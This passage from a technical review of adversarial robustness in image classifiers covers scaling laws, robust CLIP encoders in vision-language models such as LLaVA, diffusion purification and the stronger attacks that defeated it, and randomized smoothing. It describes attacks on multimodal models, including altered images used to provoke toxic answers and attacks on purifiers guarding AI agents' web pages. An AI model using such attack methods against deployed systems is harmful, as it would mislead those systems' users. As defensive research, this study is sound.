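| Elastic, occlusion and wave training | Yes | Synthetic distortions | Weak ten-step attack |
| Adversarial training on bird sounds | – | Yes | Same kinds as in training |
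| MixedNUTS | Yes | – | Attacks adapted to the mixture |

The bird-sound study has no entry for clean accuracy because its unattacked test recordings were themselves shifted.

None of these methods has main results that cover clean accuracy, a real natural shift and a strong attack together. AdvProp and Pyramid training have the best evidence on natural shifts, while MixedNUTS, Robust Alignment and the non-zero-sum method have the best evidence under attack. Researchers could fill these gaps with far less computation than training took, by testing the trained CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C and attacking the AdvProp and Pyramid networks with AutoAttack. They could also attack the shifted images to test whether a network is robust to a natural shift and an attack at the same time.

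## Whether larger models and more data close the gap

Researchers tested most of the modified training methods on small networks trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Larger networks trained on far more images have much higher robust accuracy and recover some clean accuracy. Standard models also improve with more data, so the size of the remaining gap depends on which standard model is used for comparison.

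### How large the gap is

*VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with that of several standard models. One is the best standard model on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. Another has the same architecture as the robust model being compared, or the closest architecture with a published score. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points.

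| Test | Robust models | Gap to the best standard model | Gap to the same architecture | Models with an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 10 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 30 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the sample scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, 5.9 points below the best standard model's clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, the mixture of two classifiers, has the smallest clean-accuracy gap, at 4.3 points.

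The gap between robust models and the best standard model reflects much more than adversarial training. The best standard model on ImageNet, CoCa, is a very large network trained on a huge collection of images and captions, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra training data. *VanillaBench* also reports gaps to standard models trained without extra data, but it identifies those models by their Papers with Code labels, and CoCa's 91.0% is still the best score after that filter.

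Matching the architecture gives a fairer comparison, but 94 of the 184 matches are proxies, which the table leaves out. For example, nobody has published a standard CIFAR-10 accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, a wide version of ResNet that many robust models use, so a smaller WideResNet stands in for it. The ImageNet baselines may also be too low, because many come from the original training recipes even where newer ones give better results.

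The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 87.0% to 91.4% over the same period.

### Why robustness takes more data

A calculation shows why a robust classifier can need more training examples than an accurate one. Suppose each input has 10,000 features with variance 1. For one class, each feature has a mean of either 0.2 or −0.2, and for the other class the signs are reversed. The learner does not know the signs, so it estimates the means from labelled examples and uses the estimates as weights.

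With only one example, the typical error in each estimate is five times as large as the true mean, and about 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. The classifier is still more than 99.9% accurate on clean inputs. The estimation errors are spread over so many features that they mostly cancel, and the small majority of weights with the correct sign determines the answer.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 can lower the classifier's score by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, and the estimation errors do not cancel in that sum. The typical score on a clean input is 400, but the attack can lower it by about 810, so accuracy falls almost to zero. With ten examples, the estimates are much closer to the true means, the attack lowers the score by only about 300, and accuracy under attack exceeds 99%.

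Unlike the attack in Tsipras's task, the attack here is too small to reverse the features, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict. The learner only needs enough data to find the right weights. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues used this kind of model in 2018 to argue that robust learning requires more data. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which was far more robust on its training images than on new ones, is consistent with this explanation.

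### Unlabelled and generated images

Researchers first took extra data from unlabelled photographs. Robust self-training, for example, used 500,000 of them to raise both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Later work replaced the photographs with images from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step to form a picture. A developer can generate as many of these images as the available computing power allows.

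*Auto-ART* (2026) collects RobustBench scores for two versions of WideResNet-70-16 trained with generated images. The 2021 version reached 88.74% clean accuracy and 66.10% robust accuracy. The 2023 version, which used images from a better generator, reached 93.25% and 70.69%. Both accuracies rose with no change of architecture, which is hard to explain if the earlier model's loss of clean accuracy was inherent.

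Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They also varied the quality of the images, mostly by changing the number of steps the diffusion model took. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

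$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and training set. Better images lower both B′ and E′.

The formula also shows how to divide compute between network size and number of images. For one of the better generators, the best network size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.48 and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.52. With ten times the compute, the best choice is therefore a network about 3.0 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images.

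By this standard, the best earlier network was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with less than a third as many parameters on more images, using about the same compute, and its robust accuracy was about one point higher. Their best network used 500 million training samples and reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench has the same architecture, but its internal features were simplified in an additional step after training.

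#### A predicted ceiling of 90%

The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images as good as real ones. Progress towards that level would be very slow. For the same generator, the formula predicts a loss of 0.61 after 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, still above the floor of 0.56. The best network from Bartoldson and colleagues used a little over 10²¹. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

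These predictions extrapolate far beyond the experiments. They also apply to WideResNets trained with one version of TRADES, so a better architecture or training method could change both the ceiling and the compute required. Still, the result is good evidence that scale alone will not solve CIFAR-10 with this recipe.

### Attacked images that mislead people

Some attacked images may no longer match their labels. To check this, three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. One picture of a horse had changed enough that people disagreed with its original label.

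The three people agreed with the original labels on about 64% of these images. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few labellers recognised the original object. On 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

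The study suggests that RobustBench's budget of 8/255 sometimes lets an attack change an image's correct label, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. The budget is supposed to be too small for that. Changes that fool a standard network often look like faint noise, but a network unaffected by such noise can only be fooled by more meaningful changes.

The match between human accuracy and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks. The labellers were about 25 points more accurate on the original versions of these pictures, but still misclassified about one in nine. About a third of their errors on the attacked pictures may therefore come from CIFAR-10's tiny pictures being hard to recognise even without an attack. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, not the people. The study had only three participants, all from the research team, and needs repeating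 with a larger, independent group.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Both rise by about six points, so the network is still about 17 points behind. The network's new score is probably too high, because the team looked for invalid images only among those the network misclassified. Some of the images it classified "correctly" may also have changed enough to need a different label.

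Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust ImageNet networks categorize images as people do. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks disagreed, such as one favouring "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

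The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing networks could match each choice. A better test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in creating the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Training a network to resist small changes to photographs evidently doesn't give it the same category boundaries as people.

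### Adversarial training on a billion images

Generated images have mostly helped on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used images and captions from the web. Their method, AdvXL, reduces the enormous amount of compute this would normally take by dividing training into two stages:

1. Train for a long time on shrunken images, with a weak attack of one or two steps.
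2. Train briefly on full-size images, with a three-step attack.

Most web images have captions instead of category labels, so AdvXL uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the new image network learns to produce a matching vector for the image, even when an attacker has altered the image.

The table shows how accuracy changed as the researchers increased the network size, the variety of images and the length of training. ViT-H is larger than ViT-L. Each network also trained on ImageNet, and the researchers attacked it using 20-step PGD with a budget of 4/255.

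| Network | Additional dataset | Images processed in first stage | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M (web) | 2.56 billion | 80.5 | 62.2 |
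| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (web) | 5.12 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Using the larger network raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points with ImageNet alone but by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K, so large networks seem to need more varied data. Adding ImageNet-21K without training for longer also raised the ViT-L's clean accuracy by 1.0 point and its robust accuracy by 1.4 points. In the last two rows, the dataset and the length of training both changed, so their effects can't be separated.

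The largest AdvXL network, which has about a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, where the previous best was 59.6%. More data also improved robustness outside the threat model. The network was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but it resisted ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks much better than earlier ℓ∞-trained networks. Its robust accuracy against ℓ1 attacks was 46.7%, up from 33.8%, though it still misclassified more than half the images.

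AdvXL's clean accuracy is close to the 84.3% that ARES-Bench reports for a standard ConvNextL trained only on ImageNet, so in that sense scale made up for the usual loss. But the same ConvNextL reached 86.6% with standard pre-training on ImageNet-21K, and CoCa's 91.0% is 7.1 points above AdvXL's accuracy. Comparing AdvXL with a standard network of the same size, trained on the same billion images, would show how much accuracy adversarial training still loses, but Wang and colleagues did not report such a network. They also did not test AdvXL on naturally shifted images.

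### Standard pre-training does not stop attacks

A large training set greatly improves natural robustness even without adversarial training, as pre-training did for most networks in ARES-Bench. CLIP is a more extreme example. It can classify images "zero-shot", meaning without training on the test's categories, by comparing each picture with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". OpenAI trained its version on 400 million captioned pictures. At the higher of two image resolutions, the model scores 76.6% on ImageNet, 77.5% on ImageNet-A and 71.7% on ObjectNet, but an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255 reduces all three scores to zero.

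*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that convolutional networks pre-trained on very large image collections were no more robust to attack than networks without such pre-training, and were sometimes less robust. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reported that Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, had a robust accuracy of 28.7% on captioning and 37.9% on question answering when attacked.

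*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured natural robustness, despite its title. It tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against random noise, masks, altered objects, ImageNet-C corruptions and ImageNet-R drawings. None of these "attacks" were optimised against the network being tested. Ten times more data lowered the "attack success rate" by 3.2% on average, and a network ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. Models trained on smaller but carefully selected collections sometimes beat those trained on much larger ones, so image quality also matters.

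Adding adversarial training after standard pre-training doesn't remove the trade-off either. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially fine-tuned an ImageNet-pre-trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10. It reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 43.6% under 20-step PGD, far below the WideResNets trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. Updating only the 5% of parameters most affected by the attacks saved memory and sometimes improved robustness. The comparison with the WideResNets isn't controlled, but it suggests that a modest amount of standard pre-training is a poor substitute for adversarial training on much more data.

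### Robust vision-language encoders

CLIP's image encoder supplies the visual input for many larger AI systems, so an attack on the encoder can affect all of them. Training CLIP adversarially from the start takes a lot of compute. Two methods, TeCoA and FARE, instead briefly train the finished encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures. TeCoA trains it to match each attacked picture with the text for its category. FARE uses no labels and trains it to keep its output for an attacked picture close to the original CLIP's output for the clean one.

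In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested both methods and then trained their own encoder, ΔCLIP, on attacked images throughout. They first used about 5 billion small images, then 512 million at medium resolution and 128 million at high resolution, with stronger attacks at each stage. Training took about a week on 256 of Google's AI chips.

Each cell in the next table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent, first on unattacked images and then on images attacked with a budget of 4/255. The TeCoA and FARE versions shown were also trained with that budget.

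| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 75.5 / – | 69.8 / – | 70.8 / – | 87.8 / – | 68.9 / – | 59.6 / – |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 76.6 / 0 | 70.9 / 0 | 77.5 / 0 | 89.1 / 0 | 71.7 / 0 | 61.0 / 0 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 / 42.5 | 64.1 / 30.6 | 19.8 / 3.0 | 74.4 / 41.9 | 39.6 / 13.1 | 54.2 / 34.3 |
| FARE | 70.8 / 35.4 | 62.2 / 23.3 | 23.7 / 2.6 | 80.2 / 40.7 | 43.9 / 9.7 | 56.7 / 30.9 |
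| ΔCLIP | 74.8 / 60.0 | 66.7 / 49.4 | 46.1 / 21.6 | 91.3 / 81.5 | 63.3 / 42.9 | 68.3 / 57.4 |

TeCoA lost only 0.6 points on ImageNet compared with the 224-pixel CLIP that it started from, but it lost 51 points on ImageNet-A and 29 on ObjectNet. Its accuracy on a set of car models fell from 77.9% to 37.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that brief training on ImageNet overfits the encoder to that dataset. FARE lost less on most of the other datasets, probably because it is trained to preserve CLIP's original outputs.

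ΔCLIP avoided most of these losses. It was more accurate under attack on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch than ARES-Bench's adversarially trained SwinB was without an attack. The two groups may have scored some of the sets differently, but the differences in accuracy are large. On ObjectNet, ΔCLIP scored 42.9% under attack and SwinB scored 15.5% without one. ΔCLIP was also tested against attacks on naturally shifted images, a test that most studies of adversarial training omit.

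It is less clear how much natural performance ΔCLIP gave up. ΔCLIP is larger than the CLIP models in the table and was trained on more images, with additional computer-written captions, so it should have been more accurate before any loss from adversarial training. Yet it scored lower than the 336-pixel CLIP on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. OpenAI's CLIP is known to do unusually well on ImageNet-A, which may explain part of that difference. On satellite photographs, ΔCLIP scored 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for the 336-pixel CLIP, and an attack lowered ΔCLIP's score to 5.0%.

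#### Inside larger models

The gains carry over to LLaVA, a system that connects an image encoder to a language model. With the original CLIP, LLaVA answered 71.5% of questions correctly on the standard VQAv2 test, but 0.3% under an attack with a budget of 4/255. With ΔCLIP, it answered 74.8% correctly without an attack and 59.6% under attack.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) examined which robust encoders work well in these models. They trained a linear map from each encoder's outputs to CLIP's, then measured zero-shot accuracy under attack. AdvXL encoders did well, while networks adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse. Scale alone was not enough, and adversarial training on captioned images seemed to matter most.

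The order of training matters too. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained a LLaVA system with an ordinary CLIP encoder, it performed worse both with and without attacks. Wang and colleagues tried the same thing, and their model stopped working entirely. Both groups succeeded when they started with a robust encoder. In Malik's tests, the additional training then raised question-answering accuracy under attack by 4.3%.

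The robust encoders also made it harder to use altered images to provoke toxic answers from the language model, although nobody had trained them for this. They cannot protect against text-only attacks.

### The best published results

The table lists some of the strongest adversarially trained models with published scores. MeanSparse is an extra step applied to two of them after training. A dash means the study reporting the scores included no naturally shifted test sets.

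| Model | Year | Test and ℓ∞ budget | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | – |
| MeanSparse Swin-L | 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | – |
| AdvXL, largest network | 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9 | 71.0 | – |
| ΔCLIP | 2025 | ImageNet zero-shot, 4/255 | 74.8 | 60.0 | Five datasets |

VanillaBench's July 2026 sample includes the two MeanSparse models but not AdvXL. Its newest models date from 2024, so the CIFAR-10 score may no longer be the highest. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports better results from transformers than from WideResNets on small datasets.

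ΔCLIP, from January 2025, is the only one of the four with scores for clean, shifted and attacked images. Its robust accuracy comes from two of AutoAttack's four attacks, run on 1,000 images per dataset, so running all four might lower it somewhat. The published results also omit ImageNet-C, whose fog and reduced-contrast images would test the main weakness that adversarial training causes in smaller networks. Anyone with the trained encoder could run both tests with little compute. Training a standard encoder of the same size on the same images would take much more, but it is the only direct way to measure how much adversarial training still reduces natural performance at this scale.

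## Defences that do not rest on adversarial training

The most robust networks were all trained on attacked images, which often takes a great deal of computation, and they still make many mistakes under attack. Some researchers have therefore tried other defences. Diffusion purification cleans up an image before an ordinary classifier processes it, while randomized smoothing takes a vote among a classifier's predictions for many noisy copies of the image. A more radical proposal is to look for a different kind of model to replace today's networks.

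### The case for a different kind of model

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, made the radical proposal. Adversarial training dates from the earliest work on adversarial examples and was still the most effective defence when he wrote. He took this as a sign that researchers had framed the problem badly. His argument has three main premises:

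- Research concentrates on changes that are small in some norm and hard to see, which are a narrow part of the problem.
- Human vision copes with small changes and with most natural ones, so a single system can have both kinds of robustness.
- Existing networks share the same building blocks and rely on fragile features such as texture.

He concludes that researchers should look for new classes of models instead of patching the old ones.

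Borji is right that small perturbation budgets are a narrow test. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to misread a road sign doesn't need to hide the change if nobody is checking the sign. Norms also measure similarity poorly, since a slight shift or rotation of an image can be large in ℓ2 norm but almost invisible to people. Borji would count any altered input, however large the change, as an adversarial example if its correct label stays the same and the model gets it wrong.

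That describes the goal better, but it is much harder to train or test against, because someone has to know whether the label is still correct. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that tracks the correct label is as hard as classifying the images. Small perturbation budgets mostly avoid this difficulty. Borji's definition includes small changes as well as large ones, so a network that fails at 8/255 also fails his broader test.

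Human vision shows that a system can be both accurate and hard to fool, at least up to human accuracy. How hard people are to fool is less certain, because nobody can compute a brain's gradient the way an attacker can compute a network's. People have therefore never faced the kind of attack that reduces a standard network's accuracy to zero.

One objection to Borji is that optical illusions show human vision can be fooled too. He answers that people are far more robust than networks at recognising objects, and that their few harmless errors are an evolutionary trade-off for reliability. He adds that different illusions exploit different brain functions, such as motion processing and grouping, and that illusions take skill to make, whereas one gradient step is often enough to fool a network. The last point is weak because that step requires access to the network's gradient, and someone with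 the gradient of a viewer's brain might make illusions just as quickly.

Borji also discusses an experiment in which images designed to fool several networks misled people who had little time to look. He objects that the changes were visible, that the effect was small, and that ordinary distortions such as blur might explain it. Attacks on Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust network later misled some of the people who labelled the pictures, but people still did much better than the network, which is enough to support Borji's second premise.

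The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. People differ from networks in what they learn from as well as in how their brains work, and their robustness might come from years of watching moving scenes and handling the objects in them. Familiar kinds of network have also become more robust since 2022, mostly through more data and computation. But Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of the computation needed to match people is large enough to be a good reason to look for something better.

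Borji suggests copying several features of the brain. He thinks the most important missing feature may be feedback connections, which carry signals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. He also mentions horizontal connections within a stage, and eye movements that select one part of a scene at a time. He proposes these as research directions and does not test any of them.

Borji's proposal to favour shape over texture has been tested more, with mixed results. Adversarial training already pushes networks towards shape, which helps with drawings but not with fog or unusual viewpoints. Changing the architecture has not removed the vulnerability so far, since vision transformers without adversarial training are also easy to attack. Borji would not count that as evidence against him, since he puts transformers in the same class as convolutional networks, partly because they use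 a convolution to process each patch. Without a clearer definition of a new class, it is hard to say what result would refute the proposal.

### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which leaves the classifier unchanged and works on its input. It uses a diffusion model in three steps:

1. Fade the image slightly and add random noise.
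2. Run the diffusion model from that point, removing the noise in many small steps.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step computes

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon$$

where x_a is the attacked image, ε is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time t* increases. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, we calculate that α is then about 0.90. The picture keeps 95% of its strength, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0–255 scale. The attack can change each value by at most 8, so the noise largely drowns it out.

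Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but too much noise destroys the object in the image. In *ADBM* (2024), a later study of purification, increasing the noising steps from 100 to 150 lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9% and raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0%.

Purification is attractive because it needs no threat model. A developer can train the diffusion model on ordinary images alone and put it in front of an existing classifier. In the original tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure reached 89.0% accuracy on clean images and 70.6% under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra training data reached 65.2% under attack.

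It did even better against attacks that adversarial training had not covered. The next table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 budget is 1, twice the usual one, and the spatial attack moves pixels instead of changing their values.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
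| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

Even on these figures, purification had drawbacks. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, clean accuracy was 67.8%, about eight points below the standard ResNet-50 in ARES-Bench. Classifying one image took 17 seconds instead of 0.06 on the same graphics processor, which is too slow for a robot or a car.

Nie and colleagues' main tests include no naturally shifted images, but they warn that diffusion models are sensitive to colour and that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions. A purifier may help more with random noise, which its diffusion model was trained to remove, than with fog or an odd viewpoint.

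### What stronger attacks did to the claims

DiffPure is hard to attack properly because an attacker needs the gradient of the whole process, and storing every denoising step to compute it takes too much memory. The process is also random, so a change to the input that works against one draw of the noise may fail against the next.

Nie and colleagues estimated the gradient with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that numerical errors made these gradients unreliable. They approximated the process with fewer denoising steps, differentiated this approximation directly and averaged the gradient over 20 draws of the noise. PGD reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.8%, while AutoAttack reduced it only to 63.6%, so AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained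 networks, is too weak for this kind of defence. The ℓ2 result held up much better, at 79.5% with the usual budget of 0.5.

Later evaluations computed better gradients or counted success differently. The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. All but the last use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Evaluation | When the attack counts as successful | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One random purification fails | 70.6 |
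| Lee and Kim | One random purification fails | 46.8 |
| Kassis and colleagues | One random purification fails | 48.1 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Most of ten purifications fail | 39.5 |
| Liu and Wei | Purification fails with noise the attacker knows | 23.7 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any of ten purifications fails | 17.2 |
| Kassis and colleagues, low-frequency attack | Most of 128 purifications fail | 2.7 to 3.1 |

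The two re-evaluations that used one random purification agree closely, even though Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, fixed several errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients. They tested only 256 images, so small differences mean little. A figure of 47% or 48% is far below what adversarial training had already achieved in 2022. The lower figures in the table come mainly from giving the attacker more chances or more information.

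#### Trying the same image again

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had already pointed out that testing a single purification understates the risk from an attacker who resubmits an image. If an altered image has a 20% chance of fooling each purification, it will probably fail on the first try, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Some systems block a user after a few failures, but a spam filter usually lets the sender try again.

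A natural remedy is to purify the same picture several times and take a majority vote. With ten purifications per decision, the chance that at least five fail is only about 3%. Kassis and colleagues found that voting raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 17.2% to 39.5%, but it requires ten times as many purifications.

Voting did not stop a low-frequency attack that changes neighbouring pixels together and limits the change with a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a norm. Smooth changes survive the added noise better than pixel-by-pixel ones. Accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier didn't help, and accuracy was 0.8%. The original hope that purification would work against any attack therefore looks unfounded.

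Kassis and colleagues attribute the weakness to the purifier being a neural network itself. An attacker can choose changes to the input that steer the denoising towards a picture of the wrong class, so the output may not be a clean version of the input. MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier, did even worse in their tests. Its reported robust accuracy had been 92.7%, apparently because the original test left out most of the gradient. When they restored the gradient, its accuracy was 25.8% with majority voting.

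#### How much of the protection is real

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, fixed the noise and revealed it to the attacker. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% under ordinary PGD to 23.7%, and on ImageNet it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. They regard the lower figures as the real robustness and attribute the rest to randomness spoiling the attacker's gradients. Nie and colleagues had seen signs of this earlier, when removing the randomness from the denoising steps cut robust accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%.

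The 23.7% is best understood as the robustness of a purifier whose noise an attacker can predict. If the defender can keep the noise secret, some of the difference between the two figures is real protection, since no attacker without the noise can do as well as one who has it, but repeated attempts weaken that protection.

Liu and Wei also found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64. Purification helps by compressing the differences between images. With the noise fixed, a set of slightly different versions of one image shrinks from a radius of 1.0 to 0.24, so the clean and attacked versions end up close to each other even though both have moved away from the original. More denoising compresses the set further, and robust accuracy with known noise was 0.1% after ten steps and 35.3% after 150.

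Purifiers are still hard to test. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) used an attacker who knows the defence to test purifiers that clean up the web pages AI agents look at. Running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points. In a separate check on ten pages, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 128, enough to turn any page a uniform grey, yet the two purifiers tested still had accuracies of 30% and 35%. Unless an agent can guess correctly about a third of the time from a blank page, the attack missed changes that would have worked.

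The same problem could affect brain-inspired models with feedback, which may also run many steps for each image and make the gradient hard to compute. A high score under AutoAttack alone would be weak evidence that such a model is robust.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also adds noise, but it comes with a proof. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier from an ordinary one. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

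If the most common answer has a probability p of more than one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the result:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This is Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to a flat decision boundary, with the share of noisy copies that get the same answer in place of the share of errors. Their formula requires a roughly flat boundary, but smoothing doesn't. Of all the classifiers that answer "frog" for a share p of the noisy copies, the one most vulnerable to a given attack has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack, at a distance R from the input. An attack shorter than R leaves more than half of the copies on the "frog" side of that boundary, and any other classifier still answers "frog" for at least as many.

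#### A worked radius

Suppose the noise has σ = 0.25, and the classifier answers "frog" for 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a picture. The estimated probability is 0.99, but the true value could be slightly lower, so the certificate uses a cautious bound. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.989. Then Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, and

$$R=0.25\times 2.29\approx 0.57$$

Every change with an ℓ2 length below 0.57 leaves the answer as "frog", including changes that no existing attack can find. This limit is above RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The guarantee could be wrong only if the sample of noise was unrepresentative, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

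A guarantee within an ℓ2 radius of 0.57 does not cover the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by the same amount produces an ℓ2 change about 55 times that amount, so the guarantee covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.6/255, a third of the usual budget. It also does not extend to fog or small rotations, which usually change the pixels by far more than the radius allows.

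#### Accuracy and cost

With this noise level, Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 67% of clean ImageNet images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For ImageNet-sized images, that radius corresponds to an ℓ∞ change of about a third of one grey level, so the 49% isn't directly comparable with the robust accuracy of networks tested at 4/255.

Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies. Using fewer copies lowers the radius that a defender can prove. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, the certified radius is about 0.62 if all 1,000 copies agree and 0.95 if all 100,000 agree. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise and lowers clean accuracy. Kassis and colleagues regard certification as too slow for practical use and point out that many changes too subtle to see fall outside the certified radius.

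The next table compares the defences on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 in each case. The figures for adversarial training come from ARES-Bench.

| Defence | Clean (%) | Result under attack | Cost of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | About 0% at 4/255 in ℓ∞ | One pass |
| Adversarial training | 66.1 | 34.1% at 4/255 in ℓ∞ | One pass |
| DiffPure | 67.8 | 40.9% at 4/255 in ℓ∞, before stronger attacks | About 276 times as long |
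| Randomized smoothing | 67 | 49% certified at 0.5 in ℓ2 | 100,000 passes to certify |

All three defences reduce clean accuracy by eight to ten points, though they work in very different ways. The loss therefore isn't specific to adversarial training. A likely cause is that all three make the classifier depend less on fine detail, which both noise and small attacks corrupt.

Smoothing needs a classifier that works well in noise, so it probably affects accuracy under natural shifts much as noise training did in Yin and colleagues' tests, helping with noise and blur but hurting in fog. A developer could instead use a diffusion model to clean up each noisy copy before it reaches the classifier. Liu and Wei cite work in which this combination gave useful certificates, but its performance in fog would still need testing.

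### Images that networks recognise and people do not

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, support Borji's view that networks perceive images very differently from people. They studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. For most of their classifiers, the manifold for cats, for example, contains every possible image to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 of being a cat.

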